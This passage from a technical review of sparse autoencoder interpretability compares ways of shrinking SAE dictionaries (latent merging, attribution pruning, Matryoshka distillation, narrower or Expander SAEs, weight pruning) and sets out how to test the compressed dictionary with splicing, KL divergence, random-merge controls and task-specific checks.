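They call this topic merging, but it merges only the descriptions. Every latent remains under its topic, so the number of topics can be changed without retraining. Their SAEs had 3,072 latents, which they sorted into between 50 and 500 topics. To test the topics on text, they gave a language model five words from one topic and one from outside it, and had it pick out the outsider. It succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, where guessing would give 17%. These scores were better than those of all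 eight existing topic models they tested, but they don't measure whether the latents in a topic could replace each other. Like these topics, the groups that Cao and colleagues made to simplify circuit diagrams can be undone.

Lee and colleagues compared shared labels with shared directions. They trained one SAE on images and another on text, then gave matching latents the same index without changing their directions. The right caption for an image came first in 16.0% of searches. This compares with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both images and text, and 7.1% for the better of two methods that force features to share a latent. That method also raised the reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105, while the separate SAEs had an error of 0.089 with the same total number of parameters.

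## Keeping latents by their effect on predictions instead

Merging combines latents that look alike, regardless of how much the model uses them. Another way to get a smaller dictionary is to estimate how much each latent affects the model's predictions and keep those with the largest effects. A researcher can also train a narrower SAE from scratch, or keep every latent and store fewer numbers for each.

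### Scoring latents with gradients

Ablating every latent on every token takes far too much compute, but attribution can estimate all the effects at once. It needs one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss changes with each number inside the model. Let $L$ be the next-token loss and $g_u=\partial L/\partial h_u$ its gradient at token position $u$. If latent $j$ fires there with strength $z_{u,j}$, ablating it changes the loss by roughly $-z_{u,j}\,(g_u\cdot d_j)$. The gradient-times-activation score is the size of that change:

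$$A_{u,j} = \bigl|\,z_{u,j}\,(g_u\cdot d_j)\,\bigr|.$$

If a latent fires with strength 5, and each unit along its direction lowers the loss by 0.02 nats, its score is 0.1 nats.

Without the absolute value, the scores would largely cancel. A latent that makes "dog" more likely lowers the loss when "dog" comes next and raises it when another word does. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, these first-order effects average out to zero.

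The score is a linear estimate, so it can be far too small where the model is already confident. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the correct one leads by 6 logits, all due to one latent. The loss is 0.0025 nats and barely changes with small changes in the lead, so the score is only 0.015. Ablating the latent gives each token a probability of one half and raises the loss by 0.69 nats, about 47 times the estimate.

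Attribution also doesn't detect duplicates. If two identical latents share a contribution equally, each gets half the score, so selecting by score may keep both or delete both.

### Distilling a core from Matryoshka SAEs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use this score to find a small core of latents that stay useful from one training run to the next. They build on the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several dictionaries nested inside each other. The first few hundred latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first few thousand the next, and so on up to the full width. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

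$$\sum_{m\in M}\|h-\hat{h}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $M$ is the list of sizes. (A further term keeps latents from dying.) The first latents have to reconstruct the activation without help, so they tend to capture general features and leave the details to later ones. This discourages absorption. A latent for "starts with S" can't leave the word "short" to a more specific latent if the smallest dictionary doesn't contain one.

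The distillation works in cycles:

1. Take a trained Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest dictionary on a sample of tokens. A latent's overall score is the 0.99 quantile of its scores, the value that it exceeds on only 1% of tokens.
2. Rank the latents and keep the smallest set whose scores add up to 90% of the total. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE with the core at the front, so that every nested dictionary includes it. Copy only the core's encoder rows and freeze them. The biases, the whole decoder and all other latents start afresh.
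4. Train the new SAE, score the core together with the smallest group of other latents, and select the next core.

Using a high quantile selects for latents that score highly more than once, and a single outlier token affects it less than it would the maximum. During these cycles, core latents can fire freely and BatchTopK limits only the others, to about 320 per token, because competition for places would otherwise distort the scores.

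Martin-Linares and Ling started from a published SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran seven cycles, using 500 million tokens of text. Their final core was the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. The core's stability depended on how many latents were active per token. In shorter trials, few latents carried over between cycles at 20 to 80, many did at 160 or 320, and training collapsed at 640.

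As a check, they trained one SAE with the distilled core and another with a core of random directions. During training, the SAE with the random core almost stopped using it, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using it. This shows only that the selected directions are better than random ones. A harder test would have used a core of trained latents chosen without regard to attribution.

The new SAEs built around the core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests in SAEBench, a public benchmark suite. The gains were clearest for absorption and for RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of something, such as a city's country, leaves its other attributes unchanged. But the scores for written explanations fell sharply in the SAEs with the fewest active latents. The new SAEs did not limit how many core latents could fire, so they had more active latents in total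 than the nominal figure. A version with the usual limit on all latents showed similar trends.

This method does not make the dictionary smaller, since every SAE in the benchmark had all of its roughly 65,000 latents, and the core made up only about 0.3% of them. Martin-Linares and Ling did not evaluate the 197 core latents alone, so their result doesn't show that a dictionary of 197 would be enough. The 90% threshold also applied only to the effect of the candidates in each cycle, not to the effect of the whole dictionary.

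The core can reduce the labelling work, because the same encoder directions reappear in each new SAE. The old labels still need checking, since the new biases and decoder can change how often a latent fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

### What a selection by attribution can miss

The 0.99 quantile gives a zero score to any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, however much it matters when it does fire. With 320 active latents per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 65,536 fires on about 0.5% of tokens, so at least half of the dictionary would score zero. This does little harm in distillation, where each new SAE can relearn the rare features, but deleting latents from a finished dictionary by the same rule would lose those features permanently.

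Averaging the scores instead of taking a quantile keeps rare latents from being ignored, but the scores still depend on the text used to compute them. Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested this in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, using a Pythia-70M SAE with 32,768 latents and a known circuit of 56 latents that an earlier study had linked to subject–verb agreement. When they calculated attribution on text written for the agreement task, the top-scoring latents included most of the circuit.

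| Latents kept | Number | Circuit latents found |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 328 | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Top 2% | 656 | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Top 5% | 1,639 | 55 of 56 (98%) |

On generic web text, the share found fell to 0.04, or about two of the 56, so pruning the dictionary with that text would have deleted nearly all of the circuit. Choosing the right text requires knowing in advance which tasks matter, and that isn't possible when the dictionary is meant for open-ended exploration.

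Splitting can cause another kind of loss. Sarkar and Deka applied a fixed score threshold to Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of increasing width. They found that 328 latents passed at a width of 16,384, but only 171 passed at 65,536. They suggest that single latents had split in two, with each half falling below the threshold, but they had not saved the decoder directions needed to check this. If they are right, deleting low-scoring latents could remove both halves of a feature that mattered when it was whole. Merging the halves first would avoid this.

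At a width of 1,048,576, the number above the threshold had grown to 1,427, about 4.35 times the original count, while the number of latents that fired at all had grown 15.6 times. This suggests that most of a very wide dictionary has little effect on predictions, so there should be plenty to prune. But the ratio depends on the threshold. With one ten times lower, the count grew 21 times, faster than the number of firing latents, and the result failed the robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. (Their appendix reports a steadier growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times over an overlapping range of thresholds, and they don't explain the difference.)

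Attribution predicts the effect of activation patching better than the effect of deletion. On 1,000 latents, attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, which swaps in a value from another input, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation, which amounts to deleting the latent. Attribution is therefore useful for shortlisting latents to delete, but the final decision should depend on an ablation test.

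Sarkar and Deka compared the latents with the highest attribution scores to control latents of similar magnitude and found no difference in the average cosine between their decoder directions and the rest of the dictionary. A researcher therefore can't use this average to identify the important latents and protect them from a merge. The average also doesn't show whether important latents have near-duplicates, because it covers thousands of directions and one close neighbour would barely change it.

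### Training a narrower dictionary

Training a narrower SAE avoids having to choose which latents to keep, and the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues suggest that halving the width of a very large SAE reduces accuracy only slightly. However, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for the features in its data mixes correlated features into the latents it has, rather than just leaving some features out.

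Their simplest case has one latent and two features, with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ at right angles. Suppose $f_1$ is present alone on 30% of tokens, both are present on 10%, and neither is present on the rest. If the latent uses the same direction, $\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$, for its encoder and decoder, the average energy it captures is

$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1\,(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2.$$

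A latent that represents only $f_1$ has $\theta=0$ and captures 0.40 of the total 0.50. The best angle, about 17 degrees, captures 0.43 and cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.07. At that angle, the latent has a cosine of 0.96 with $f_1$ and 0.29 with $f_2$. It is a leading principal component, like the energy-weighted merge of two latents, but it arises without a deliberate merge.

An L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging here, because $f_2$ appears only together with $f_1$ and the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as a pure one would. If $f_2$ can also appear alone but is more common alongside $f_1$, a strong enough penalty can restore the pure latent. The penalty doesn't help if the two features are negatively correlated, in which case the latent includes a negative component of $f_2$.

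To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same text. If the old latents had been carrying parts of the missing features, those parts should move to the new latents. They measured how much the old decoder directions differed between the two versions within the space spanned by the new latents, then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536.

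They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent learned to fire on CSS stylesheets. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link to stylesheets. Before the addition, a researcher using the "rel" latent for steering or detection would also have steered or detected stylesheets to some extent.

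This damage differs from that of a merge, which affects a known group of latents that anyone with the original dictionary can compare with the merged version. In a narrow SAE, small amounts of missing features may contaminate almost any latent, with no record of which ones.

Matryoshka training is a partial remedy. It reduces absorption and lets a researcher cut the dictionary to any of its nested sizes without retraining. But the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. Chanin and colleagues reduce hedging by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. For a parent feature and its more specific children, hedging adds some of each child to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two nearly cancel. In a toy model with three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents.

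A weighted Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B had five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on three kinds of test: feature splitting, detecting concepts with a few latents, and ablating one concept's latents without affecting other concepts. However, giving the inner levels more weight worked better on a test of removing spurious correlations, which should measure much the same thing as the ablation test. A single set of weights also can't balance every feature.

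Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Some features came in parent-child pairs, where the child appeared only with its parent. Plascencia ran ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, with 20 random starts each. None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent, and none recovered all the features.

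These results don't rule out hedging, because none of the ten combinations had fewer latents than features. Plascencia also ran all 165 combinations with a faster training method, and a third of those 3,300 SAEs had only 128 latents. They contained no merges either, but a latent counted as merged only if it lay within 0.05 of a mixture of exactly two features, so one that blended many features couldn't count. In the ten original combinations, most latents matched nothing well. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73 with it, and 10 to 28 times too many latents were active.

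Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. A narrower or compressed dictionary can therefore have low reconstruction error even if its latents match hardly any real features. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the experiment used one synthetic dataset and the oldest SAE design.

### Storing fewer numbers per latent

A dictionary can take up less memory without having fewer latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) keeps all the latents but limits each decoder direction to $d$ nonzero entries, in random positions fixed before training. With $m$ dimensions and $n$ latents, the decoder has $dn$ learned values instead of $mn$, and the encoder reuses them.

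For Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model from Alibaba, $m$ is 2,048. With 16,384 latents and $d=7$, the decoder has 114,688 learned values instead of 33.6 million, or 293 times fewer. The table compares Expander SAEs with ordinary SAEs by loss recovered. Replacing the layer's activations with zeros raises the next-token loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that goes away when the SAE's output is used instead of zeros. Every SAE had 64 active latents per token and was applied to layer 12 of either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

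| Latents | Entries per decoder direction | Learned decoder values | Loss recovered, Qwen | Loss recovered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2,048 (ordinary SAE) | 33.6 million | 0.983 | 0.958 |
| 16,384 | 102 | 1.67 million | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| 816 | 2,048 (ordinary SAE) | 1.67 million | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| 16,384 | 30 | 0.49 million | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| 240 | 2,048 (ordinary SAE) | 0.49 million | 0.906 | 0.767 |
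| 16,384 | 7 | 0.11 million | 0.828 | 0.608 |

The smallest Expander SAE kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's recovered loss on Qwen but only 63% on Llama. At equal size, a much narrower ordinary dictionary did better on both models. Mendoza-Smith attributes most of the narrower dictionary's advantage to the Expander SAE's encoder, because that advantage nearly vanished at the smaller of the two matched sizes when a search replaced the encoder in choosing each token's active latents. The search processed 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder. On Pythia-70M, Expander SAEs did better than narrow dictionaries of equal size even with the ordinary encoder.

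The comparison also shows that loss recovered is a poor measure of the number of distinctions in a dictionary. On Qwen, an SAE with 240 latents, more than a quarter of which fire on every token, scored about as well as one with 16,384.

Extreme compression also made the latents harder to interpret. Two language models rated the coherence of 25 latents from each of several Pythia-70M SAEs from 1 to 5. The ordinary SAE averaged 3.59 and an Expander SAE with $d=200$ averaged 3.72, which is no real difference, but one with $d=7$ averaged only 2.83. An Expander SAE is a new dictionary, so labels for an existing SAE's latents don't carry over. The SAEs in the main experiments were also trained on only 200,000 tokens, far fewer than a typical published SAE.

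Starting from a trained SAE worked better than using an Expander SAE of the same size, but it required a second training run. On Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith kept the 200 largest of the 512 entries in each decoder direction and retrained. This recovered 0.934 of the loss, compared with 0.902 for the Expander SAE and 0.947 for the original SAE.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned finished SAEs without retraining them. They used WANDA, which sets individual weights to zero but deletes no latents. It scores each weight by its size times the strength of the input it multiplies, so a small weight on a strong input can be kept.

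On the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, removing 25% of the SAE's weights had almost no effect. The share of variance explained stayed at 0.867, and the KL divergence after splicing fell from 0.114 to 0.112 nats. Removing 50% lowered the variance explained to 0.828 and raised the KL divergence to 0.189 nats. On RAVEL, the SAE with half its weights removed did better on some attributes and worse on others. In GPT-2 Small, removing 90% of the weights raised the reconstruction error for the residual stream only slightly.

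Gupte and colleagues were studying how to interpret compressed language models, so they evaluated every SAE on a language model with half its weights removed. The original SAE was therefore already working on activations it had not trained on, and pruning it might have a different effect on the intact model. The percentage of memory saved is also smaller than the percentage of SAE weights removed, because a sparse file has to record where the remaining weights are. With two-byte weights and one extra bit per position, removing 25% of the weights saves about 19% of the memory, and removing 50% saves about 44%.

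### Comparing these routes with merging

| Route | Data needed | Compute | Can it be undone? | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by decoder cosine | None to find pairs, some text to fit new encoder rows | Seconds to search, then a small fit for each merge | Yes, group by group, from a saved copy | The difference between the merged latents |
| Deleting latents with low attribution | Text that covers every task of interest | One forward and one backward pass over the text | Yes, latent by latent, from a saved copy | Latents for rare events or for tasks missing from the text |
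| Training a narrower SAE | A full training corpus | One training run | No, the new latents don't match the old | Clean separation of correlated features |
| Training an Expander SAE | A full training corpus | One training run | No, for the same reason | Accuracy of the directions, and coherence at the smallest sizes |
| Removing SAE weights | A sample of text | One pass over the text, plus optional retraining | Yes, from a saved copy | A little accuracy in many latents at once |

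Distillation does not fit in this table because it keeps the dictionary at full width. It also requires the most compute, with seven training runs to find the core and another for each SAE built around it.

The best method depends on what has to shrink. Deleting latents by attribution makes sense for a monitor that watches for a few known behaviours, because the developer can supply text in which those behaviours occur. Removing weights suits a developer who needs a smaller file but wants to keep the existing labels. Merging is better for removing repeated labels, and it is the only one of these methods that deliberately keeps a replacement for what it removes.

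Attribution can also help to choose merges. When one parent of a merged pair fires alone with strength $z$, the merged latent at its best still misses $z(d_1-d_2)/2$. Multiplying this by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,z\,g\cdot(d_1-d_2)\,\bigr|.$$

Two latents can each have a high individual score but a pair score near zero, if the later layers respond only to what their directions share. One backward pass over a text provides the gradients for a whole shortlist of pairs. A high pair score is a good reason to keep two latents separate, but a low one is weaker evidence for merging them, because the score can be far too small where the model is confident and doesn't cover tokens outside the text.

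## Testing the predictions of the whole compressed dictionary

The pair score is only a linear estimate of the damage from one merge, while splicing measures the actual combined effect of all the merges.

### How the splicing test works

Mendoza-Smith describes the usual procedure. He takes 1,000 passages of 128 tokens not used to train the SAE and runs the language model on each passage three times. One run is normal, one replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with zeros, and one replaces it with the SAE's reconstruction. Testing a merge requires a fourth run, which uses the merged dictionary's reconstruction instead.

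Each run has a next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. If $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution at position $t$ and $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss over $T$ positions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ln p_t(x_{t+1}).$$

The change in cross-entropy is $\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{normal}}$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports this difference because the model would still have its normal loss even if the reconstruction were perfect.

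KL divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, whichever token comes next. If $q_t$ is the distribution after splicing, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

and the usual figure is its average over all positions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Changes at different positions can cancel in the average loss but not in the average KL divergence. Suppose splicing lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.4 to 0.2 at one position and raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 at another. The loss rises by 0.69 nats at the first position and falls by the same amount at the second, so $\Delta L$ is zero. If a single other token has all the remaining probability at each position, the KL divergences are 0.105 and 0.092 nats, which average 0.098. For a well-calibrated model, $\Delta L$ and the average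 KL agree over a large enough sample, but on a limited sample $\Delta L$ also depends on which tokens happened to come next.

Measuring reconstruction error is no substitute for splicing the reconstruction into the model and measuring the loss. In Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith measured almost the same relative error for an ordinary SAE on layer 3 (0.342) and an Expander SAE on layer 5 (0.341), but the first recovered 0.947 of the loss and the second only 0.036. The ordinary SAE on layer 5 scored −0.55, which means that its reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing the activations with zeros did.

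Within one family of SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that KL and $\Delta L$ both follow a smooth power law in reconstruction error when only the width varies. The pattern broke when they changed the number of active latents after training. Merging also changes a dictionary after training, so it may break the pattern too.

### What one percentage point of loss recovered means

Loss recovered expresses the result as a share of the damage that zeros would do:

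$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the normal loss is 3.44 nats and the zero-ablated loss is 12.73, a gap of 9.29, so each percentage point of the score is worth 0.093 nats per token. Perplexity is $e^L$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and an extra 0.093 nats raises it by about 10%. The ordinary SAE raises the loss to 3.93 and perplexity from 31 to 51, even though its score of 0.947 is close to the maximum of 1.

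The scale changes from layer to layer. The table uses Mendoza-Smith's losses, and its last column gives the score of a model that ignores the text and gives every token the same probability. (Pythia-70M has about 50,300 tokens to choose from and Qwen2.5-3B about 152,000, so the uniform guesser's loss is 10.83 or 11.93 nats.)

| Model and layer | Normal loss | Zero-ablated loss | Nats per percentage point | Score for uniform guessing |
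|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 3.44 | 8.93 | 0.055 | −35% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.44 | 12.73 | 0.093 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2.29 | 15.98 | 0.137 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2.29 | 23.30 | 0.210 | 54% |

Zeroing the residual stream usually makes a model's predictions worse than uninformed guesses, so a dictionary can score well against that baseline while losing much of the model's predictive ability. Gao and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, yet the spliced model predicted only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Merging features produces even smaller differences in loss, so it is better to report them in nats.

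### Comparing with the full dictionary as well

The merged dictionary inherits the errors of the full one. On Pythia-70M, the full dictionary already raises the loss by 0.49 nats per token. If merging brought that increase to 0.50, the score would fall from 94.7% to 94.6%, and a reader who saw only the 94.6% couldn't tell how much of the increase came from merging.

Subtracting one distance from the other doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the full dictionary gives it 0.6 and the merged one 0.4, with a single alternative each time. Both dictionaries are 0.020 nats from the original, so the merge seems to have changed nothing. But the KL divergence from the full dictionary's prediction to the merged one's is 0.081 nats. This direct comparison,

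$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_t^{\text{full}}\,\|\,q_t^{\text{merged}}\bigr),$$

measures how far the merge moved the predictions. It can't show whether they moved towards the original model or away from it, so a researcher needs the comparison with the original too.

Another way to isolate the merge is to run the later layers on

$$h + \bigl(\hat h_{\text{merged}} - \hat h_{\text{full}}\bigr),$$

which is the original activation plus only what the merge changed. If the merge changed nothing, the predictions match the original model's exactly. This removes the SAE's own error from the comparison, but it doesn't test the merged dictionary as a replacement for the activation, so it complements ordinary splicing.

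### Why averages hide rare damage

The merge worked out earlier, with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and sensitive later layers, added 0.38 nats of KL divergence each time the merged latent fired. If that latent fires on one token in 100,000, the average KL over all tokens rises by only 0.0000038 nats. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, about 24,000 such merges would lower the loss recovered by one percentage point.

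Most tests also use too little text to measure the damage from such a merge. Mendoza-Smith's passages contain 128,000 tokens, so a latent this rare would fire about once, with a 28% chance of not firing at all. In 500,000 tokens, it would fire about five times. If the effect of merging varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the average effect over those tokens would have a standard error of 0.00014 nats, about 37 times the damage.

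A latent this rare may be the one that a researcher built the dictionary to find. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) classes latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000 as "almost dead", which is reasonable when the goal is reconstruction.

### What to report besides the mean

Upper quantiles of the direct KL reveal damage spread across many rare merges. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 such merges, which fire on different tokens and together affect 1% of the text. The average KL rises by only 0.0038 nats, but the 99.9th percentile falls among the damaged tokens and would be around 0.38 nats. A single rare merge would not show up in the 99.9th percentile, which reflects damage only when it affects more than one token in a thousand.

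To see a single merge, average the direct KL over the positions it affects. Let $S$ be the positions where either parent fires in the full dictionary or the merged latent fires in the compressed one. The conditional average is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_t^{\text{full}}\,\|\,q_t^{\text{merged}}\bigr),$$

and in the example it would be 0.38 nats instead of 0.0000038. $S$ has to include the parents' firings. A merged latent with a badly fitted encoder row may stay silent on tokens that used to activate a parent, and an average over its own firings would leave out exactly those failures.

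The effect can also appear at later tokens, because attention in the later layers carries information forward. When Gao and colleagues ablate a latent at a token, they record the change in the logits at that token and the next 15. The same window would work for testing a merge, although damage from neighbouring firings may then overlap.

Collecting enough firings takes the most compute. If the KL varies by about 0.4 nats from one firing to the next, 100 firings give a standard error of 0.04, which is enough to recognise an average of 0.38. For a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, collecting 100 firings takes about ten million tokens of text. The later layers only have to run on passages where one of the latents fires, and the earlier layers run once for all versions of the dictionary.

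Reporting results separately for each domain, such as code, legal text and other languages, helps for the same reason. If a domain makes up 1% of the text and contains all of a latent's firings, the merge's effect on that domain's average is 100 times its effect on the overall average. For the rare merge this is still only 0.00038 nats, but a domain where dozens of merges do damage will stand out. Increases and decreases in loss can cancel within a domain's total, so the direct KL is the better measure here too.

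Confidence intervals should treat the document as the unit of sampling. A rare latent may fire 20 times in one article and nowhere else, and those 20 tokens are not 20 independent observations. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents when they compare dictionaries, and they run both SAEs on the same positions. Running the original and merged dictionaries on the same positions removes variation in how hard the text is to predict from the comparison.

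### Controls for a merge

A small KL divergence doesn't show that the similarity search found good merges. When fewer than 1% of the latents change, as they would in a TopK dictionary with few duplicates, almost any set of merges may give a small divergence.

For comparison, the researcher merges the same number of randomly chosen pairs by the same method. Two random decoder directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so merging them loses about half the energy when one parent fires alone, compared with 5% for a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Random merges should therefore do clearly more damage. If they don't, the test is too insensitive to tell a good merge from a bad one. The average loss had this problem when Cao and colleagues swapped latents between layers.

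The random latents need to match the merged ones in firing frequency and energy. Zhang and Wang found that near-duplicates are concentrated among the dominant latents, while most of a dictionary consists of weak ones. An unmatched random sample would consist mostly of weak latents, and merging them would look harmless just because they are weak. Random pairs will also fire together less often than similar pairs, so co-activation is worth reporting for both groups.

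Pruning to the same width tests whether merging is better than deletion. For each merged pair, the researcher deletes the parent with less energy and leaves the other unchanged. If the pruned dictionary predicts as well as the merged one, building new latents had no benefit. For a harder comparison, the researcher deletes the latents with the lowest attribution scores anywhere in the dictionary until the widths are equal.

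Dictionaries that store the same number of values can perform differently because of how those values are arranged, as one of Mendoza-Smith's controls shows. He compared Expander SAEs with SAEs that had the same number of nonzero entries per decoder direction but confined them to a few shared blocks of positions. With 200 entries per direction on Pythia-70M, confining the entries to blocks lowered the loss recovered from 0.902 to 0.829 and raised the share of latents that never fired from 0.7% to 6.2%.

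Every control needs the same refitting as the merged dictionary. If the researcher trains the merged SAE on another 100 million tokens, the pruned version, the randomly merged version and an unmerged copy should get the same training. Otherwise the extra training may hide damage caused by merging, or the researcher may wrongly attribute that damage to the training.

These tests are more informative when run at several cut-offs than at one. A researcher could merge at cosines of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and plot the direct KL against the number of latents left, alongside the controls at the same widths. A sharp bend in the curve would show where merging starts to remove things the model uses. The researcher should choose the final cut-off on one set of documents and test it on another, because the best of several cut-offs on one sample will look a little better than it is.

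### Testing a particular task

Ordinary web text contains few examples of any one skill, so a dictionary can do well on it and still fail at that skill. Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common check. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", measures how strongly the model favors the correct name.

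*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses two tests on this task in GPT-2 Small. The sufficiency score is the average logit difference with the reconstructions in place of the original activations, divided by the normal average of about 3.3. The necessity test removes the reconstruction and gives the model only the average activation plus the SAE's error, $h-\hat h$. If the model can still do the task, the error contains information that the dictionary lacks.

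Suppose the logit difference is 0.3 with the average activation alone and 0.9 with the error added. The error restores 0.6 of the 3.0 that the average removed, so the necessity score is $1-0.6/3.0=0.8$. This score is well suited to testing merges because a merge moves the difference between the two parents out of the reconstruction and into the error. If other latents carry enough of the same information to keep sufficiency high, necessity could fall first.

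Both scores are ratios of averages, so a few prompts with very large logit differences could dominate them, as Makelov and colleagues point out. On their prompts, the differences stayed close to the mean. They replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads, so their results don't transfer directly to an SAE on the residual stream.

### When reconstruction error is equal but readouts differ

A study from July 2026 measured how much two reconstructions of equal quality can differ in what they preserve. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, looks at linear readouts, which are simple predictors fitted to activations, for example to tell whether a sentence is in the past tense. (These are the "decoders" of the title, and have nothing to do with an SAE's decoder.)

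Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation per row and $y$ a list of target values, one for each row. Ridge regression fits a readout while penalising large weights, and its predictions are

$$K_X\,y, \qquad \text{where } K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting a new readout to the reconstructions $\hat X$ gives the predictions $K_{\hat X}\,y$. The readout distortion for that target is $\|K_X y-K_{\hat X}y\|^2$.

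Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error but different distortions for the same target. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first SAE has a distortion of 0.037 for a target that picks out the first activation and 0 for a target that picks out the second. For the second SAE, these two distortions are swapped.

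Deshpande then trained SAEs with readout distortion as an extra term in the loss. The main experiment used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Deshpande compared three such SAEs with ordinary ones, each pair trained from the same starting weights on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. With the new term, reconstruction error was at most 0.3% lower, but average readout distortion was 10.6–11.4% lower. The new SAEs preserved 67–69% of the random targets that Deshpande tried clearly better than the ordinary ones did, but did clearly worse on 9–10%.

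A readout can adapt to the reconstructions because it is refitted on them, but the language model's later layers keep their old weights. If an SAE rotated every activation the same way, refitted readouts would work as well as before, but the later layers would receive activations they couldn't use properly. Deshpande therefore also spliced the reconstructions into the unchanged model.

| Test in the unchanged GPT-2 Small | New SAEs compared with their ordinary partners |
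|---|---|
| KL from the original model, on web text | 0.9%, 2.6% and 2.2% lower |
| Accuracy on IOI prompts | 2.39, 0.88 and 1.51 percentage points lower |

The new SAEs were slightly better on half a million tokens of web text but worse on a specific task that the original model gets right 99.7% of the time. Both differences appeared in all three pairs, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. So neither low readout distortion nor a low average KL was enough to preserve performance on that task.

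The study covers one layer of a small model and doesn't involve merging. Still, merging changes a dictionary far more selectively than retraining does, and there is no obvious reason to expect its damage to be spread more evenly over tasks. In artificial data, Deshpande also protected a family of targets chosen in advance, which cut the median distortion of those targets by 25% without visibly worsening reconstruction. Someone refitting a merged dictionary could try the same with the tasks they care about.

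Deshpande's pass mark is useful to copy, with some care. Before opening the final test data, Deshpande decided that the new SAEs' KL could be at most 1% worse, and required the whole confidence interval to stay below that limit. For a full dictionary with a KL of 0.1 nats, a 1% limit would allow an increase of 0.001 nats, enough to hide about 260 merges like the rare one above.

### What a pass establishes and what it leaves open

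If a merged dictionary stays within a strict limit on new text and does clearly better than the random merges, the later layers can use its reconstructions about as well as the full dictionary's on text like the test text. For any one merge, how much a pass can rule out depends on how many times the merged latent fired. If it fired 100 times, independently and without serious damage, the true rate of serious damage could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

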